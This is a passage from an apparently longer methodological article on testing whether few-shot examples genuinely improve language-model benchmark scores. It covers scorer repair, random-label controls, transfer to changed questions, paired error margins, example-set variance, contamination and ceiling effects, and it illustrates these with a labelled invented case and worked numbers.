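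Comparing numbers teaches nothing about malicious software, so the larger model must already have had most of what it needed to tell the sequences apart, and the easy labels helped the probe find it. But some of the 0.87 score may come from a quirk in the data. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could raise its score by detecting the difference in style.

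Even with the easy labels, the probe too was overconfident about political opinions, and its output on factual accuracy also followed political leaning. Adding the unlabelled hard questions to its training helped only in some cases. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise warn that training on easy questions works less well when the hard questions are too different.

A probe also differs from a prompt because it reads a signal inside the model, whereas examples in a prompt have to change what the model writes. Easy examples in the prompt did not significantly help with Sun and Saparov's harder puzzles. Putting Canavan and colleagues' number comparisons in a prompt before the command sequences would show whether easy examples can draw out the ability the probe found.

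## A complete test, with numbers

Someone who has seen a few-shot gain can combine many of the tests described so far into one experiment, because the tests can share questions and examples. The experiment needs about 1,000 questions like the examples (familiar questions) and another 1,000 that follow the same rule but differ in some chosen way (changed questions). For the film benchmark, the changed questions could be three-page reviews.

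| Step | Questions | Prompt and scorer | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | Instruction only, original scorer | The starting score |
| 2 | Familiar | The same outputs, repaired scorer | Correct answers that the scorer missed |
| 3 | Familiar | Instruction and examples with random labels | The layout, label space and inputs |
| 4 | Familiar | The same examples with correct labels | The pairing of inputs with labels |
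| 5 | Changed | Instruction only | A baseline for the changed questions |
| 6 | Changed | The same prompts as in step 4 | Whether the gain carries over |

The repaired scorer marks everything from step 2 onwards. The model version, sampling settings, output limit and instruction stay the same throughout.

The instruction should describe the task clearly and name the permitted answers. If the original zero-shot prompt didn't do this, the tester needs another zero-shot run with a better instruction before adding examples. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* reports such a run on 500 realistic questions about civil time. Phi-4 scored 28.0 per cent with a minimal prompt and 45.0 with detailed instructions, so the instructions added 17 points. A tester who compared the minimal prompt with a few-shot prompt containing those instructions would have credited these points to the examples. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 10.2 to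 13.2 per cent with the instructions and to 51.8 after eight examples were added, so most of its gain came with the examples. Some of that gain may still be format matching, because 36 per cent of Qwen's answers had no valid format when it had only the instructions. If those answers were right as often as the valid ones, they would account for about 7 points of the gain.

Saving the full prompts and reading a few is also worthwhile. Lin (2026, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*) found that some prompts meant to include a video's transcript had included no text, and had to correct an earlier result.

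### How many example sets and orders

Ten randomly chosen example sets, each in two random orders, are a reasonable start. With 1,000 questions of each kind, steps 3, 4 and 6 together require 60,000 answers. Each prompt in step 3 should have its own random labels.

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, on 15 models, with 500 test questions per dataset. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.25 points between sets and 1.97 points between orders of the same set. For GPT-5 Nano, the order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

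If the tester only wants the average gain, testing 20 sets in one order each is better than testing 10 sets in two orders each, because each new set also brings a new order. Testing two orders per set shows how much the order matters. Long worked solutions may need more than two orders, since Chung and colleagues found that results varied more between orders as they added solutions.

### What to decide in advance

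The tester should decide before the main run how many questions and example sets to use, which comparisons to make, what counts as a changed question, and how large a gain would matter. The scoring rule should also be final by then, so it's best to fix any problems with it on a separate batch of outputs.

Without such decisions, it is easy to try several prompts and report the best one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the expected inflation: the standard deviation between prompts times the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten example sets with a standard deviation of 2.25 points, that is

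1.54 × 2.25 = 3.5 points

Picking a good example set is legitimate if the tester does it on separate questions, but then the zero-shot instruction deserves the same tuning.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard. Researchers register their prompt and analysis, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompt to that model. This would help test a general claim about examples, but not answer a question about one existing model.

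### The error on a difference

Both prompts answer the same questions, so the comparison should be paired. Suppose that adding correct labels turns b wrong answers right and c right answers wrong, out of n questions. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

This is the paired standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends, apart from a negligible correction. If 150 of 1,000 answers change, the second term is small enough to ignore, and

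- standard error = √(0.15/1,000) = 0.0122, or 1.22 points
- 95% margin = 1.96 × 1.22 = 2.4 points

An unpaired comparison of 68 and 74 per cent would have a margin of error of 4.0 points. Pairing reduces the margin because a hard question tends to be hard under both prompts, and that shared difficulty cancels out.

A margin of 2.4 points doesn't mean that the test will reliably detect a gain of 2.4 points. A true gain of exactly that size would be statistically significant only about half the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain. If 15 per cent of answers change, a gain of 3 points needs

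n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 questions

With 1,000 questions, the gain would have to be about 3.4 points. Kotawala also warns against adapting the output of calculators for unpaired tests. In one example, a common shortcut gives 515 questions when the paired test needs 1,028.

Small tests can even get the direction of an effect wrong. When Lin repeatedly drew 200 questions from a set of 900, the effect had the opposite sign to the result on the full set in 35.8 per cent of draws.

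The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Five rewordings of each of 200 reviews provide less information than 1,000 separate reviews. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. A tester with grouped questions can estimate the error by resampling whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases. That paper also compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. A tester can do the same here by running the zero-shot prompt twice. If much more than 5% of repeated comparisons show a significant difference, the margins are too narrow.

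### Adding the error from example sets

The 2.4-point margin covers only the choice of questions and the model's varying answers to them. A different set of examples would have given a different gain. If s is the standard deviation of the gain between sets and k is the number of sets, then

total standard error = √(1.22² + s²/k)

With Li and colleagues' 2.25 points for s, the margins are:

| Example sets | 95% margin on the gain |
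|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 2.6 points |

Adding questions can't make up for too few example sets. With a single set, the margin would stay above 4.4 points however many questions the tester used. Messing makes the same point about prompt wording and finds that the usual standard error on MMLU is 57 per cent too small. That figure also includes variation from the choice of model, so the shortfall would probably be smaller in a test of one model.

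In a real experiment, the tester should calculate s from the differences between scores. To compare correct with random labels, the tester subtracts one score from the other within each set and takes the standard deviation of the ten results. Both prompts use the same inputs, so some of the inputs' effect on the scores cancels.

The margins in the table are slightly too wide because part of the spread between sets comes from the limited number of questions and is counted twice. Averaging each question's result over several prompts makes it less noisy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in comparisons between models, variation in the answers usually causes more error than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can help a lot. If the model's answers vary, the zero-shot prompt should also be run several times.

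### An invented case

Suppose the experiment on the film benchmark gives these scores:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Zero-shot, original scorer | 52 |
| 2. Zero-shot, repaired scorer | 63 |
| 3. Random labels | 68 |
| 4. Correct labels | 74 |
| 5. Changed questions, zero-shot | 50 |
| 6. Changed questions, correct labels | 53 |

The repair doesn't affect the few-shot score, because the original scorer could already read those answers. The apparent gain is therefore 74 − 52 = 22 points, which splits into

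- marking: 63 − 52 = 11
- examples with random labels: 68 − 63 = 5
- correct labels instead of random ones: 74 − 68 = 6

The real gain is 11 points on familiar questions and 3 on changed ones, which makes the transfer ratio 3/11, or 0.27.

The 11 points from marking have no sampling error for these 1,000 reviews, because the tester counted the scorer's mistakes. As an estimate for other reviews of the same kind, they have a margin of error of about 2 points. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" on the wider population they represent.

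For the other differences, suppose that 15 per cent of answers change and that the ten example sets vary as much as Li and colleagues' did. The margin is then 2.8 points. The differences of 5 and 6 points are clearly above zero, but the 3-point gain on changed questions could be anything from 0.2 to 5.8. Because the experiment makes three comparisons, a stricter test would allow each a 1.7 per cent chance of a false alarm instead of 5. That widens the margin to 3.4 points, and the gain on changed questions is no longer clearly above zero. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for such calculations, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public ranking were not significant after this kind of correction.

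Half of the 22-point gain came from marking, so the full figure overstates any improvement in the model's judgement. The other 11 points remained after the repair, so scoring error doesn't explain the whole gain. The labels also mattered, since correct ones beat random ones by more than the margin of error. The full benefit did not carry over to changed questions, where the gain was 8 points smaller, with a margin of about 4 even if the errors in the two gains are unrelated.

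The 5 points could come from task recognition, from correcting a preference for one label, or from fixing format problems that the scorer repair could not. The 6 points may overstate what the model learned from the labels, because random labels can mislead it. The 3-point gain on changed questions could be part of the 5 points or part of what the model learned from correct labels. If the 5 points had carried over in full, that gain should have been at least 5, unless the correct labels did some harm on those questions.

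It would help to run the random-label prompts on the changed questions. If the model also scored 53 with those, the correct labels would have added nothing there, and if it scored 50, the whole gain would depend on the correct labels. It would also help to replace the examples with a written statement of the complaint rule. If the model then scored 74 on the familiar reviews, the examples would have done no more than a clearer instruction could.

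### From patterns of results to conclusions

In this table, "equal" means the difference is too small to matter and the margin is narrow enough to rule out one large enough to matter.

| Pattern, after repairing the scorer | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot equals correct labels | The apparent gain came from marking |
| Random labels equal correct labels, and both beat zero-shot | The gain came from format, label bias or task recognition. Whether the model can learn a new rule is undecided |
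| Random labels equal zero-shot, and correct labels beat both | The gain depends on correct labels |
| Random labels score below zero-shot, and correct labels above it | The labels matter, but the gap between correct and random labels overstates the learning |
| Correct labels beat random ones on both kinds of question, and the gain carries over in full | Good evidence that the model learned a rule, unless a shortcut also works on the changed questions |
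| The gain appears only on familiar questions | Undecided between a rule that is too narrow and changed questions that are too demanding |
| The gain carries over, but random labels do equally well on both kinds of question | Format or recognition carried over |
| The margin includes both zero and a gain that would matter | Undecided. The test needs more questions or example sets |
| Some example sets help and others hurt | The average may hold, but it doesn't predict the effect of a particular set |

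Two prompts may differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Lin's method of choosing video frames beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 4.1. The interval excludes a gain of 5 points, but not one of 3.

### Test questions too similar to the examples

If a test question nearly repeats an example, the model can copy the answer. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) measured this on 200 hard MATH problems by putting one worked solution in the prompt. A solution to a near-duplicate or paraphrased problem raised accuracy by 12 to 13.5 points. A solution that used the same method with different numbers gave no significant gain. With only 200 problems, the test could have missed a benefit of a few points from the method, but the gain from near-duplicates is too large to be chance.

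Near-duplicates are most likely when a benchmark generates its questions from templates or when a tester picks the examples most similar to each question. Removing them before the experiment is better than relying on the changed questions to expose the problem, since the changed questions may resemble the examples too.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A model may have seen the test questions in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to check base models for this. The researchers gave each model a few-shot prompt and let it keep writing after its answer, then compared the text with the rest of the test set. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1 per cent of GSM8K's test questions with their answers, none of which were in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8 per cent.

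Contamination can distort the experiment in either direction. If the model recalls the answers without examples, adding examples can improve its score only slightly. If the examples trigger recall by putting the prompt in the benchmark's own layout, they seem to help, but the gain disappears on newly written questions, just as it would if the model had learned too narrow a rule.

The paper adjusts scores by marking every leaked question wrong, which cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2 to 17.2 per cent. That is a cautious way to rank models, but in a comparison of prompts it would hide any real difference on the leaked questions, so it is better to leave them out of every step. Finding no leaks doesn't prove that a benchmark has none, because the check counts only exact copies.

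### Scores near the ceiling

A model that scores 96 per cent without examples can gain at most 4 points from them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks could no longer reliably separate the best models. Such a benchmark may still be hard enough for a smaller model, so the tester needs to check the zero-shot score of the model being tested.

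Harder questions solve the problem, but picking the ones the model got wrong in the zero-shot run would skew the test. Some of those errors were bad luck, so the model's score on them would rise on a second attempt even with the same prompt. It is safer to pick questions that a different model got wrong.

### A single example set

In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested eight older models with five sets of 20 examples, each in 20 orders. For nearly all models and datasets, a single example could raise or lower the score substantially, depending on which one it was. Average accuracy across all prompts levelled off after about eight examples, as earlier studies had reported, but accuracy for individual prompts kept rising and falling up to 20. Someone who tests only one set might therefore conclude that 12 examples are better than eight, or that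 examples do harm, when another set would have shown the opposite.
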